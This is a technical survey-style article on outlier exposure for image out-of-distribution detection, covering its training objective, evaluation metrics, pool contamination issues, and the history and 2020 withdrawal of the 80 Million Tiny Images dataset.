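# Large generic image collections as outlier pools for outlier exposure: 80 Million Tiny Images and its replacements

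## Outlier exposure and the image pool it needs

Outlier exposure (OE) trains an image classifier to give low confidence on images that belong to none of its classes. The classifier learns its normal task from labelled images, the in-distribution (ID) data. During training it also sees a much broader collection of images outside its classes, called the auxiliary pool, or "pool" for short. On these images, the training pushes its predictions towards an even spread over all classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed and named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). The first standard pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, a web-scraped collection of 32×32-pixel images that was withdrawn in 2020. Researchers have since used several replacements.

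An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true class is not among the classifier's classes. CIFAR-10, a common in-distribution (ID) dataset in this field, has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, including birds and trucks. A photograph of an apple is OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar image

A classifier with $k$ classes computes $k$ raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier can't answer "none of these". Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead in one logit can give its class most of the probability. With ten classes, a logit 4.5 above nine equal others gives its class a probability of about 0.91, and doubling the lead raises that above 0.998. Hendrycks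 and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that it gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this, since its loss function covers only labelled images of the known classes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is a linear function plus a constant inside each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The logits then grow at different constant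 rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and the top probability tends to one. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) challenges the intuition behind the theorem on the grounds that a digit with its pixel values scaled up is still a digit and arguably not an outlier. According to the paper, confidence depends on how strongly the features the network learned for its task are present and how familiar their combination is, so a network may well be less confident about an image that lacks those features. This fits Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation that confidence on unfamiliar images is often high in absolute terms but tends to be lower than on correctly classified images.

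That difference is enough to build a detector on. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest of the $k$ class probabilities, and its negative can serve as an outlier score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, gives the usual rule, which is to flag an image as OOD if its outlier score reaches a threshold and otherwise accept the classifier's answer. With a threshold at an MSP of 0.6, the classifier answers when its top probability is 0.8 and abstains when it is 0.5. What happens when it abstains depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists requesting human intervention, moving to a safe state and making no prediction.

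### The training objective

OE leaves this rule alone and changes the network, so that the two groups of images lie further apart in confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues take a trained classifier $f$ and fine-tune it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{pool}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x)\right].$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class of an ID image gets a high probability. The second term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction on a pool image. It requires no label for that image, only the assumption that the image belongs to none of the $k$ classes. The second term is weighted by $\lambda$, which the 2018 paper sets to 0.5 for images.

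Take ten classes and a pool image to which the classifier gives 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The pool term is

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\ln 0.91 + 9 \ln 0.01\right) \approx 4.15 .$$

The term would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, its minimum, if the classifier gave every class a probability of 0.1. Training can remove the excess of 1.85, which adds about 0.93 to the loss after weighting by $\lambda$. Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities, because the negative logarithm is large for values near zero. The gradient of the pool term with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 0.1. A training step therefore lowers the leading logit in proportion to 0.81 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.09. The gradient is zero once the prediction is uniform.

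The same prediction on an ID image, with the 0.91 on the correct class, gives a loss of only $-\ln 0.91 \approx 0.09$. The network can minimize both terms only by finding a property that separates ID images from pool images, and which property it finds depends on the pool.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tune most of their image classifiers for ten passes over the ID data, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the effect on ordinary accuracy was negligible. They tuned $\lambda$ on artificial outliers, such as noise, averaged pairs of images and photographs cut into shuffled tiles, without using the OOD test sets. At about the same time, Hein and colleagues proposed a similar two-part loss that penalises the highest log-probability on smoothed noise and on images with shuffled pixels, so it needs no collected pool. Unlike this method, OE assumes that what the network learns from real photographs of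 other things carries over to outliers it has never seen.

### The metrics, and two meanings of FPR95

An OOD test set supplies the unfamiliar images for measuring detection, and training should not have used them. Forty test images are enough to show how the usual metrics work. Suppose a classifier gives 20 ID and 20 OOD images these confidences:

| MSP | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
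| 0.95 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 14 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image gets a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution (ID) image. For example, if a test set has 400 possible pairs of one OOD and one ID image, and the OOD image has the lower confidence, and so the higher outlier score, in 370 of them, the AUROC is 92.5%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

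AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. In the example, the AUPR is about 95.2%. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. Hendrycks and colleagues test with one OOD image for every five ID images. Multiplying the ID column by five to match this ratio leaves the AUROC at 92.5% but lowers the AUPR to about 88.4%. AUPR also changes if the task is to find the ID images instead, which gives 91.8% in the balanced example. Some papers report both versions, as AUPR-out for finding OOD images and AUPR-in for finding ID images.

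FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, causes the most confusion because its meaning depends on which group counts as "positive". Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, and report the share of ID images it wrongly flags. In the example, catching 19 of the 20 OOD images means flagging everything with a confidence of 0.80 or less, which includes six of the 20 ID images, so the FPR95 is 30%. Many other papers treat ID images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images, and report the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts. In the same example, accepting 19 of the 20 ID images means accepting everything with a confidence of 0.70 or more, which includes two of the 20 OOD images, so the FPR95 is 10%.

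*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) labels the two versions of FPR95 as FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID, and notes that papers that cite one another switch between them without saying so. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out that figures called FPR95 can be "in fact different metrics". Both conventions are old and still in use. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counted ID images as positive before OE appeared, and Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) still do in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. The first version of the *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark used ID as positive, and version 1.5 changed to OOD. Papers do not always follow the convention they state. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, declares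 OOD positive but measures FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data is correctly classified.

When ID images are positive, the threshold depends only on ID data, so the same value works for every test set. Treating OOD images as positive instead gives each test set its own threshold, which nobody could know in advance in real use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to thresholds fitted to each test set for this reason. AUROC is the same under either convention.

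### Overlap between pool and test set, and ID contamination

A good score after OE is supposed to mean that the classifier can handle outliers unlike those it trained on. If the pool and the OOD test set are too similar, the score is weaker evidence of this.

The crudest form of overlap is the same image appearing in both the outlier pool and the test set. Some images in Tiny Images also appear in CIFAR-100, a common OOD test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image from Tiny Images that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

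The pool and the test set still share categories after such a removal. Both contain photographs of apples, for example, though not the same ones, so a network that has learned low confidence on apples will do well on the test without having learned anything about unfamiliar objects in general. Zhang and colleagues require training and test outliers to have no categories in common, and say that with shared categories the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. It is debatable how far overlap counts against a method rather than against the measurement of its performance. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) interprets the original formulation of OE as permitting partial overlap, and forbids it only for benchmarking, where a model could memorise the signatures of the test datasets. The 2018 paper does call for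 disjoint sets, but its filter for the CIFAR experiments removed individual images, not whole categories. In deployment, it helps if the pool happens to include the kinds of objects the camera will later record.

Source and processing overlap is harder to notice, since the pictures and the categories may both differ. For example, the pool and the test set may both consist of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels by the same routine. *CSI* (2020) attributes artificial noise in two popular test sets, resized versions of ImageNet and of the scene collection LSUN, to faulty image operations, and proposes a simple measure of smoothness to detect it. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) attributes the problem to the common nearest-neighbour method of resizing and suggests that bicubic interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, would give a more accurate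 evaluation. If the pool has these resizing traces and the ID data do not, OE trains the network to detect them, which also raises its score on a test set with the same traces.

A difference in processing between the pool and the ID data can spoil training. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the network may use "easy-to-learn cues" to satisfy the objective in unintended ways and so become a weaker detector. One way to avoid this is to take both from the same collection. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes such a setting, with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and 800 others as the pool.

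ID contamination is a different fault, in which a pool or an OOD test set contains images of the classifier's own classes, such as a truck in the pool of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues, writing about test sets, distinguish categorical contamination, where a supposedly foreign category coincides with a known one (*hayfield* and the ImageNet class *hay*), from incidental contamination, where a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky. Checking category names can catch categorical contamination, but someone has to look at the images to find incidental contamination.

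ID images in the pool make the two terms of the objective conflict, and the damage depends on how many there are. Trucks make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. If they also made up a tenth of the pool, and the network could not tell the two sets of trucks apart, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss would be lowest at a probability of 0.70 for "truck". If trucks were only one in a thousand pool images, that probability would be above 0.995. A small amount of contamination should therefore do little harm in training. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) nevertheless treats cleaning pools as a real preprocessing burden and aims to train on "noisy" ones that still contain ID images.

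The same fault does more direct damage in a test set, because a detector is penalised for correctly recognising the ID objects in contaminated images. If a tenth of the "OOD" images show ID objects, a flawless detector that accepts 95% of ID images will also accept about 95% of these, so its FPR95 will be about 9.5% instead of zero. If a weaker model misses the ID object and rejects the image, the rejection is scored as correct.

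### What a generic pool has to offer

A generic pool is one that researchers can use for many classifiers without collecting outliers for each. It has to be large enough that the network does not simply memorise it. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 for ten passes, with one pool image for each ID image, takes half a million pool images if none is repeated. The network does not need to see the whole collection, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress variety and realism as much as size. A million pictures of ten kinds of object would show the network very little of what lies outside its classes. But a more varied pool is also more likely to include the ID classes and the categories in the test sets.

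The outlier images must also match the classifier's training images in resolution. Tiny Images suits the CIFAR datasets because all of them contain 32×32-pixel images. For classifiers of larger images, Hendrycks and colleagues judged its resolution too low and used ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 categories, with the ImageNet-1K images removed. A 32×32 image enlarged several times is blurry, and a network could learn to assign low confidence to blur.

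Finally, other researchers must be able to obtain the pool lawfully. The download must be a manageable size, the terms must permit research use, and institutions must be willing to store and share the content. Tiny Images eventually failed the last requirement. *DOS* (2023), a paper on choosing outliers from a pool, notes that the original dataset contains offensive material and is permanently unavailable. Researchers also need a common pool because a new method's score can be compared with an old one only if both methods trained on the same outliers. Once papers began using different pools, even their scores for the same baseline method stopped matching.

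## 2008 to 2020: 80 Million Tiny Images becomes the default pool

80 Million Tiny Images was ten years old when OE used it as an outlier pool. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built it for *80 million tiny images* (2008) to study how many pictures a computer needs to recognise an object by finding the most similar pictures and copying their labels. They tried to collect images of everything that an English noun can name, and that breadth later made the collection an obvious source of images outside a classifier's classes.

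### How Torralba and colleagues built the collection

Torralba and colleagues took their search terms from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. They sent each of its 75,846 non-abstract nouns to seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and AltaVista, and downloaded up to 3,000 images per noun. After eight months they had 97,245,098 images. They then deleted repeated images within the results for each noun, along with images of a single flat colour. This left 79,302,017 images for 75,062 nouns, an average of 1,056 each. The search engines had returned nothing for about 1% of the nouns.

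Full-size copies would not fit on their hardware, so they shrank every picture to 32×32 pixels as it arrived. Even then the collection took up 760 gigabytes. They had tested whether people can still recognise such small pictures. Six participants sorted 585 photographs into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, forest and highway. With 32×32 colour images, the participants were right more than 80% of the time, about 7% below their score at full resolution.

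The only label on each image is the noun used to search for it, and that label is often wrong. Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 images by hand, drawn from the first 250 results of each search engine. Accuracy fell over the first hundred results and then levelled off at about 44%. OE needs no labels for pool images, so these errors do no direct harm, but they make the pool hard to clean. Deleting every image labelled "truck" would discard many images without a truck and miss the trucks found under other nouns.

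Besides objects, the collection includes scenes such as streets, beaches and mountains, and 23% of its images contain people. The same picture can appear under several nouns, because Torralba and colleagues found duplicates across nouns too difficult to identify.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection

The two CIFAR datasets are hand-checked subsets of Tiny Images. Paid students checked the images that search engines had returned for each class name, such as "ship". Each noun had at most about 3,000 images, so the students also checked the images for narrower terms, such as "cargo ship" and "frigate". They kept photo-realistic pictures with one prominent object of the right class, and rejected line drawings and cartoons. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of its ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 600 in each of its hundred classes. No class appears in both. "Truck" in CIFAR-10,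 for example, excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100.

Alex Krizhevsky's web page for the two datasets has a file that gives the position of each CIFAR-100 image in Tiny Images, with a zero for any image that came from elsewhere.

For a CIFAR classifier, the ID data and the pool share their source and processing. The network therefore can't separate the two groups by traces of resizing, one shortcut that can spoil OE, and has to use what the pictures show. Some easy cues may remain, because the students who labeled CIFAR kept only clear photographs of single objects, while the pool also contains drawings and cluttered pictures. When one CIFAR dataset serves as the OOD test set for the other, the test data also come from the same source.

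### The 2018 results on 32×32 images

Hendrycks and colleagues used Tiny Images as the pool for the ID datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which has about 600,000 training photographs of digits from house numbers. All three classifiers were Wide Residual Networks, a standard type of convolutional network. The CIFAR networks had 40 layers and trained normally for 100 passes over the data. A copy of each then trained for ten more passes with OE, starting at a hundredth of the original learning rate.

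The CIFAR classifiers were tested on eight OOD datasets. Three were artificial: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise in which every value is either −1 or 1, and computer-generated blobs with sharp edges. The others were photographs of textures, SVHN digits, two collections of scenes (Places365 and LSUN), and the CIFAR dataset the classifier was not trained on. The table gives the FPR95 in percent (lower is better), averaged over ten runs, with OOD images as the positive class.

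| OOD test set | CIFAR-10, MSP alone | CIFAR-10, with OE | CIFAR-100, MSP alone | CIFAR-100, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 0.7 | 54.3 | 12.1 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.6 | 0.5 | 39.0 | 17.1 |
| Blobs | 16.2 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 12.1 |
| Textures | 42.8 | 12.2 | 71.5 | 54.4 |
| SVHN | 28.8 | 4.8 | 69.3 | 42.9 |
| Places365 | 47.5 | 17.3 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
| LSUN | 38.7 | 12.1 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
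| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5 | 28.0 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Mean | 34.9 | 9.5 | 62.7 | 38.5 |

OE raised the mean AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The SVHN classifier was already good, and OE cut its mean FPR95 from 6.3% to 0.1% on its own nine test sets.

The artificial test sets make these averages look better. With only photographs as outliers, the mean FPR95 falls from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10, which is still a large gain, but only from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-100 classifier tuned to catch 95% of unfamiliar photographs would still reject about half of the familiar ones.

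OE barely helped when the CIFAR-100 classifier was tested on CIFAR-10 images. FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, AUROC rose from 75.4% to 75.7%, and AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. This is a near-OOD test, in which the outliers closely resemble the ID data. CIFAR-100 includes wolves, foxes, buses and pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 includes dogs, cats, automobiles and trucks. A classifier can't easily learn low confidence on dogs without also losing confidence on wolves. OE helped more in the opposite direction, lowering the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images from 43.5% to 28.0%, though this was proportionally the smallest drop on any of that classifier's test sets.

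Fine-tuning with OE raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Hendrycks and colleagues got better results by training with OE from the start, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%. They used fine-tuning for their main experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. A later result from a network trained from scratch is therefore not directly comparable with the well-known 9.5% from fine-tuning, even if it uses the same pool.

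How images are scored also matters. OE trains the whole prediction to be uniform, but the MSP uses only the largest probability. Hendrycks and colleagues also scored each image by the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which is the quantity OE minimises on pool images. With the networks unchanged, this lowered the mean FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100, but only from 9.5% to 9.0% on CIFAR-10.

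The pool also improved detectors that don't rely on class probabilities. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is pixel by pixel, was trained on CIFAR-10 but gave SVHN digits a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images. As an outlier detector, it therefore did far worse than chance, with an AUROC of 15.8%. Two passes of fine-tuning with a version of OE raised the AUROC to 75.8%, but the FPR95 on SVHN was still 86.9%, too high for the detector to be of much practical use there.

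### What removing the CIFAR images left behind

Hendrycks and colleagues do not describe how they identified the CIFAR images they removed from the pool. If they matched images by position in the collection, any copies filed under other nouns would remain. Even a perfect match would leave all the other pictures of the CIFAR classes, including many that the students had seen and rejected, such as photographs with two horses or a cartoon cat.

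The training pool therefore contains images of ID classes. On CIFAR-10 the effect is probably small. If 1,000 of the 75,062 nouns named kinds of CIFAR-10 objects, such as birds, dogs or ships, and these nouns had an average number of images with 44% labeled correctly, about 465,000 pool images (0.6%) would show one of the ten classes. Even if the network could not tell these images from ID images, the loss would still be lowest at a confidence above 0.997 on the ID images, assuming the pool images were spread evenly over the ten classes.

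CIFAR-100 is more exposed to overlap with the pool because five of its hundred classes, or 5% of the ID data, are people: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. People appear in 23% of Tiny Images. Many are small or in the background, and a network could learn the difference. But suppose a fifth of these images with people could pass for CIFAR-100 pictures, divided evenly among the five classes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss would then be lowest at a confidence of about 0.69 on an ID image of a woman, so OE would train the classifier to be less confident on some of its own classes. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how many pool images show ID classes, so it is unclear how much this overlap contributes to the gap between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results.

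Hendrycks and colleagues write that OE generalises to unseen distributions of outliers. The test images were absent from training, but similar ones were probably present. Tiny Images contains streets, beaches and mountains, as do Places365 and LSUN, and it overlaps with CIFAR-100 in classes such as apples and beavers. Torralba and colleagues estimated that a third of the images in the full collection have a non-identical neighbour whose pixels correlate with theirs above 0.8, the level above which two images become much more likely to show the same kind of thing. Since the CIFAR test images come from the same collection, many of them should have such a neighbour in the full pool.

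Still, shared categories can't explain most of the gain. Fine-tuning was so short that the networks often used only about 1% of Tiny Images, which is roughly 800,000 images, or about eleven per noun. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a fixed set of 50,000 pool images performed almost as well, and a random set of that size has two images for every three nouns. A network can't learn many test categories one at a time from so few examples. Shared categories also barely helped the CIFAR-100 classifier, which got almost no better at rejecting the dogs, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 even though its pool still contained other pictures of dogs, cats and trucks.

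The artificial test sets are the clearest evidence that OE generalizes to inputs unlike the pool. The pool came from search engines, which rarely return pure noise, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on Rademacher noise fell from 47.6% to 0.5%. Uniform noise was among the artificial outliers used to choose $\lambda$, but the network did not train on it. Hendrycks and colleagues also point to the SVHN classifier, which learned to reject emojis and icons although they describe its pool as natural images. The icons are weaker evidence, because Tiny Images also contains drawings, which is why the CIFAR students needed a rule against them.

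### Noise, generated images and smaller pools

Hendrycks and colleagues tried several sources of outliers that were easier to obtain, to see whether such a large collection of real images was necessary. For the simplest, they added noise to the ID images and treated the results as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

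They then tried images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They used a method by Kimin Lee and co-workers that trains a GAN alongside the classifier. The GAN produces images close to the boundary between the classifier's classes, and the classifier learns to have low confidence on them. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was worse than for the same architecture without a GAN (37.3% instead of 32.3%), although the AUROC rose slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained classifier on Tiny Images lowered the FPR95 to 11.8% and raised the AUROC to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the GAN barely changed the FPR95 (66.2% instead of 66.6%), and OE then lowered it to 49.0%.

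The comparison somewhat disadvantages the GAN method. Lee and co-workers had tuned a separate network for each OOD test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single network for all of them. Using a single network is the fairer test of unknown outliers, but the GAN method's published scores came from the tuned networks. The final figures also come from a classifier trained with both generated and real outliers, so they show how much real images add to generated ones. Separate experiments without a GAN show that real images are enough on their own.

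Variety mattered more than volume. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as its pool, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached a mean AUPR of 78.5%. Thirty classes gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, and further classes added almost nothing. Tiny Images gave 90.5%. These figures don't separate variety from volume, because more classes may also have meant more images. But Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the pool, and it hardly improved on the baseline. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, a number that had been nearly sufficient with Tiny Images, but they show only ten kinds of object.

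When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the pool images that were hardest for the network, detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise.

### Tiny Images spreads to one-class anomaly detection

Tiny Images soon became a standard pool in the neighbouring field of one-class anomaly detection, where a detector learns from images of one normal class and has to flag everything else. The usual benchmark, "one versus rest", treats one CIFAR-10 class, such as airplanes, as normal and draws the test anomalies from the other nine. Researchers repeat this for all ten classes and average the AUROC. Hendrycks, Mazeika, Kadavath and Song introduced OE to this benchmark in 2019, with Tiny Images as the pool.

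Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) kept that setup in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* and asked how much of the success came from specialised methods. As outliers, they used Tiny Images without the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 benchmark, handwritten letters for a handwritten-digit benchmark, and ImageNet-22K without ImageNet-1K for a benchmark of 30 ImageNet classes.

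The specialised method in their comparison, called hypersphere classification, maps each image to a point $z$ and tries to gather the normal images around the origin. In its basic form, the loss is

$$\|z\|^2 \ \text{ for a normal image}, \qquad -\log\left(1 - e^{-\|z\|^2}\right) \ \text{ for an outlier.}$$

At a squared distance of 0.1 from the origin, the loss is 0.1 for a normal image and about 2.35 for an outlier. At a squared distance of 3, it is 3 for a normal image and only about 0.05 for an outlier. Training therefore pulls normal images toward the origin and pushes outliers away, and the distance from the origin serves as the anomaly score. Keeping the region around the normal data compact is meant to also exclude anomalies that look nothing like the training outliers. An ordinary two-class classifier only learns to separate normal images from pool images, so nothing in its training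 keeps that region compact.

On CIFAR-10 the safeguard made almost no difference. The ordinary classifier reached a mean AUROC of 96.1%, against 95.9% for hypersphere classification. The 2019 method, which trains a network to recognise how an image has been rotated or shifted, had scored 95.6% with Tiny Images and 90.1% without outliers. Using the pool raised that method's score by 5.5 points, while the scores of the three methods with the pool differed by only about half a point.

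Ruff and colleagues also found that very few outliers were enough. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with only 128 random images from Tiny Images as outliers was competitive with the best methods that used none. On the ImageNet benchmark, 64 outliers were enough to beat all earlier methods. They explain this by arguing that a natural photograph contains informative detail at many scales, from overall layout to fine texture, so each one offers many examples of what is not normal. In support, they blurred the outliers but not the normal images, and detection quickly got worse. However, a classifier trained this way can learn to separate the two sets by detecting blur, which doesn't help against sharp anomalies, so the worse detection could come from this shortcut rather than from the lost information.

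They also state that their outliers contain no examples of the anomaly classes. This is true of the letters but not of Tiny Images, which still contains pictures of dogs, ships and trucks after the CIFAR images are removed. The overlap could matter a great deal on this benchmark, because the test anomalies come from those same classes. The results with 128 outliers are more reassuring than those with the full pool, because such a small random sample would contain very few pictures of the nine anomaly classes.

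*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended this work with a cleaner check, replacing Tiny Images with classes from CIFAR-100, none of which appears in the CIFAR-10 test. Performance rose with the number of classes, but even a single class worked well. A classifier trained only to separate automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not automobiles, even though the test contained no beavers. So detection on this benchmark does not require the test categories in the pool. It also depends less on variety than the 2018 experiments suggest, perhaps because one normal class is easier to separate from everything else than ten or a hundred.

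For their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Liznerski and colleagues again used Tiny Images without the CIFAR images. The ordinary classifier overtook hypersphere classification once it had about eight outliers. On the ImageNet benchmark, it needed about 256 outliers to beat the best earlier method that trained from scratch. This is more than the 64 in the previous paper because the best earlier score had risen from 85.7% to 91.6%.

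The next experiment used a single outlier. For each normal class, a search looked for the image in Tiny Images that gave the best detector and the one that gave the worst. With the best image, hypersphere classification averaged 77.7% and the ordinary classifier 69.9%. With the worst, they averaged 43.3% and 31.6%, both below chance. The search chose images by their effect on the test score, so the higher figures show what is possible with one outlier, not what a user could expect. The range shows how much results with a tiny pool depend on which images are drawn, and that hypersphere classification is less sensitive to a bad draw. Images with colours similar to the normal class were more common among the worst outliers than among the best.

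Small pools were less successful on harder tasks. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the benchmark, so that nine CIFAR-10 classes were normal and the remaining one was the anomaly, the detectors needed more outliers to do well. This setup is closer to that of a classifier with many classes. On MVTec-AD, a set of factory photographs in which the anomalies are small defects in objects such as screws and bottles, adding more random photographs hardly helped, because photographs of unrelated things provide very little information about such defects. With all of ImageNet-22K as the pool, hypersphere classification scored around 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while a specialised method scored around 99%.

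Liznerski and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2022, more than two years after Tiny Images was withdrawn. They acknowledged the dataset's offensive labels and said they had to use it to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

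## 2020: the withdrawal of Tiny Images and the 300K Random Images subset

In June 2020, Vinay Prabhu of UnifyID and Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin published a critical study of large image collections. The creators of Tiny Images took it offline by the end of the month. The researchers who introduced OE later released 300K Random Images, a small filtered subset of the collection that anyone can use in its place.

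### What Prabhu and Birhane found

*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) is mostly about ImageNet, but it includes a simple audit of Tiny Images. Prabhu and Birhane looked at the dataset's categories, the WordNet nouns that Torralba and colleagues had used as search terms. They counted the images under some of the offensive nouns and inspected samples. They also published a list of 75,846 nouns with the number of images under each.

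The nouns included racial slurs and insults for women. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports nearly 2,000 images under one racial slur and mentions categories such as "rape suspect" and "child molester". The pictures were often ordinary. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) quotes the technology news site The Register, which described pictures of women in bikinis or holding their children filed under a sexual insult. Other categories contained pornographic close-ups.

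Tiny Images labeled each picture with the search term that had returned it, and nobody chose labels for individual pictures. A photograph could therefore be labeled with an insult just because the word appeared near it on a web page.

The study's detailed statistics describe the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Prabhu and Birhane ran face-detection models on it and found people in 83,436 images. They used another model to score images for sexual content to narrow the search. According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), five volunteers then checked about 7,000 images by hand and unanimously judged 61 to be pornographic, voyeuristic or similarly intrusive. VentureBeat attributes photographs taken up women's skirts to Tiny Images, but the hand-checked list that includes such photographs comes from ImageNet. A similar census of Tiny Images would have been difficult because a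 face in a 32×32 image may be only a few pixels wide.

Prabhu and Birhane also objected that the people pictured in Tiny Images had never agreed to be included. About 23% of the collection, or roughly 18 million images, contains people, and they count none of its images as consensual. They also count none in ImageNet, Places and Open Images, which researchers have considered as replacement pools. Open Images consists of photographs with Creative Commons licences, but Prabhu and Birhane argue that such a licence covers only copyright and does not show that the person in the photograph agreed to its use for training.

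They recommended deleting only the offensive categories from Tiny Images, as the ImageNet team had planned to do with 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people. They also wanted large datasets to stay open so that outsiders could audit them.

### Why the creators withdrew everything

Torralba's first response was close to that recommendation. According to Futurism, he told The Register that the dataset was offline so that the offending images and categories could be removed, and that he and his colleagues should have screened the images by hand. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then clarified that the dataset would stay offline permanently.

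Torralba, Fergus and Freeman explained the decision in a public letter, quoted in The Next Web and VentureBeat. They apologised for the derogatory categories and offensive images, and blamed an automated collection procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet. They wrote that the dataset was too large to inspect and its images so small that people can have difficulty recognising their content, so manual inspection, "even if feasible", would not guarantee the removal of every offensive image. They promised not to put the dataset back online, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete any downloaded copies.

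At one second per image, checking 79.3 million images would take one person about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. A large team could manage that, but more staff would not solve the harder problem, which is the low resolution. In the creators' 2008 test, people usually recognised the scene in such small pictures, but not nearly reliably enough to certify that a collection contains nothing offensive.

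Deleting the categories named with slurs would have taken minutes, but it would have left offensive pictures that the search engines had returned for harmless nouns. The creators wanted a guarantee that no offensive images remained, which a filter based on unreliable labels can't provide.

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) uses the retraction as a case study and argues that even a small number of problematic images can cancel out the advantage of a dataset's size. In OE, the effect of these images on the trained network is tiny. The 2,000 images under the racial slur make up about one in 40,000 of the collection, so a training run that draws 800,000 pool images would include about 20 of them. The slur itself would not be used in training, since OE ignores the labels of pool images, and the finished classifier could not output it, since it can only choose among its own classes.

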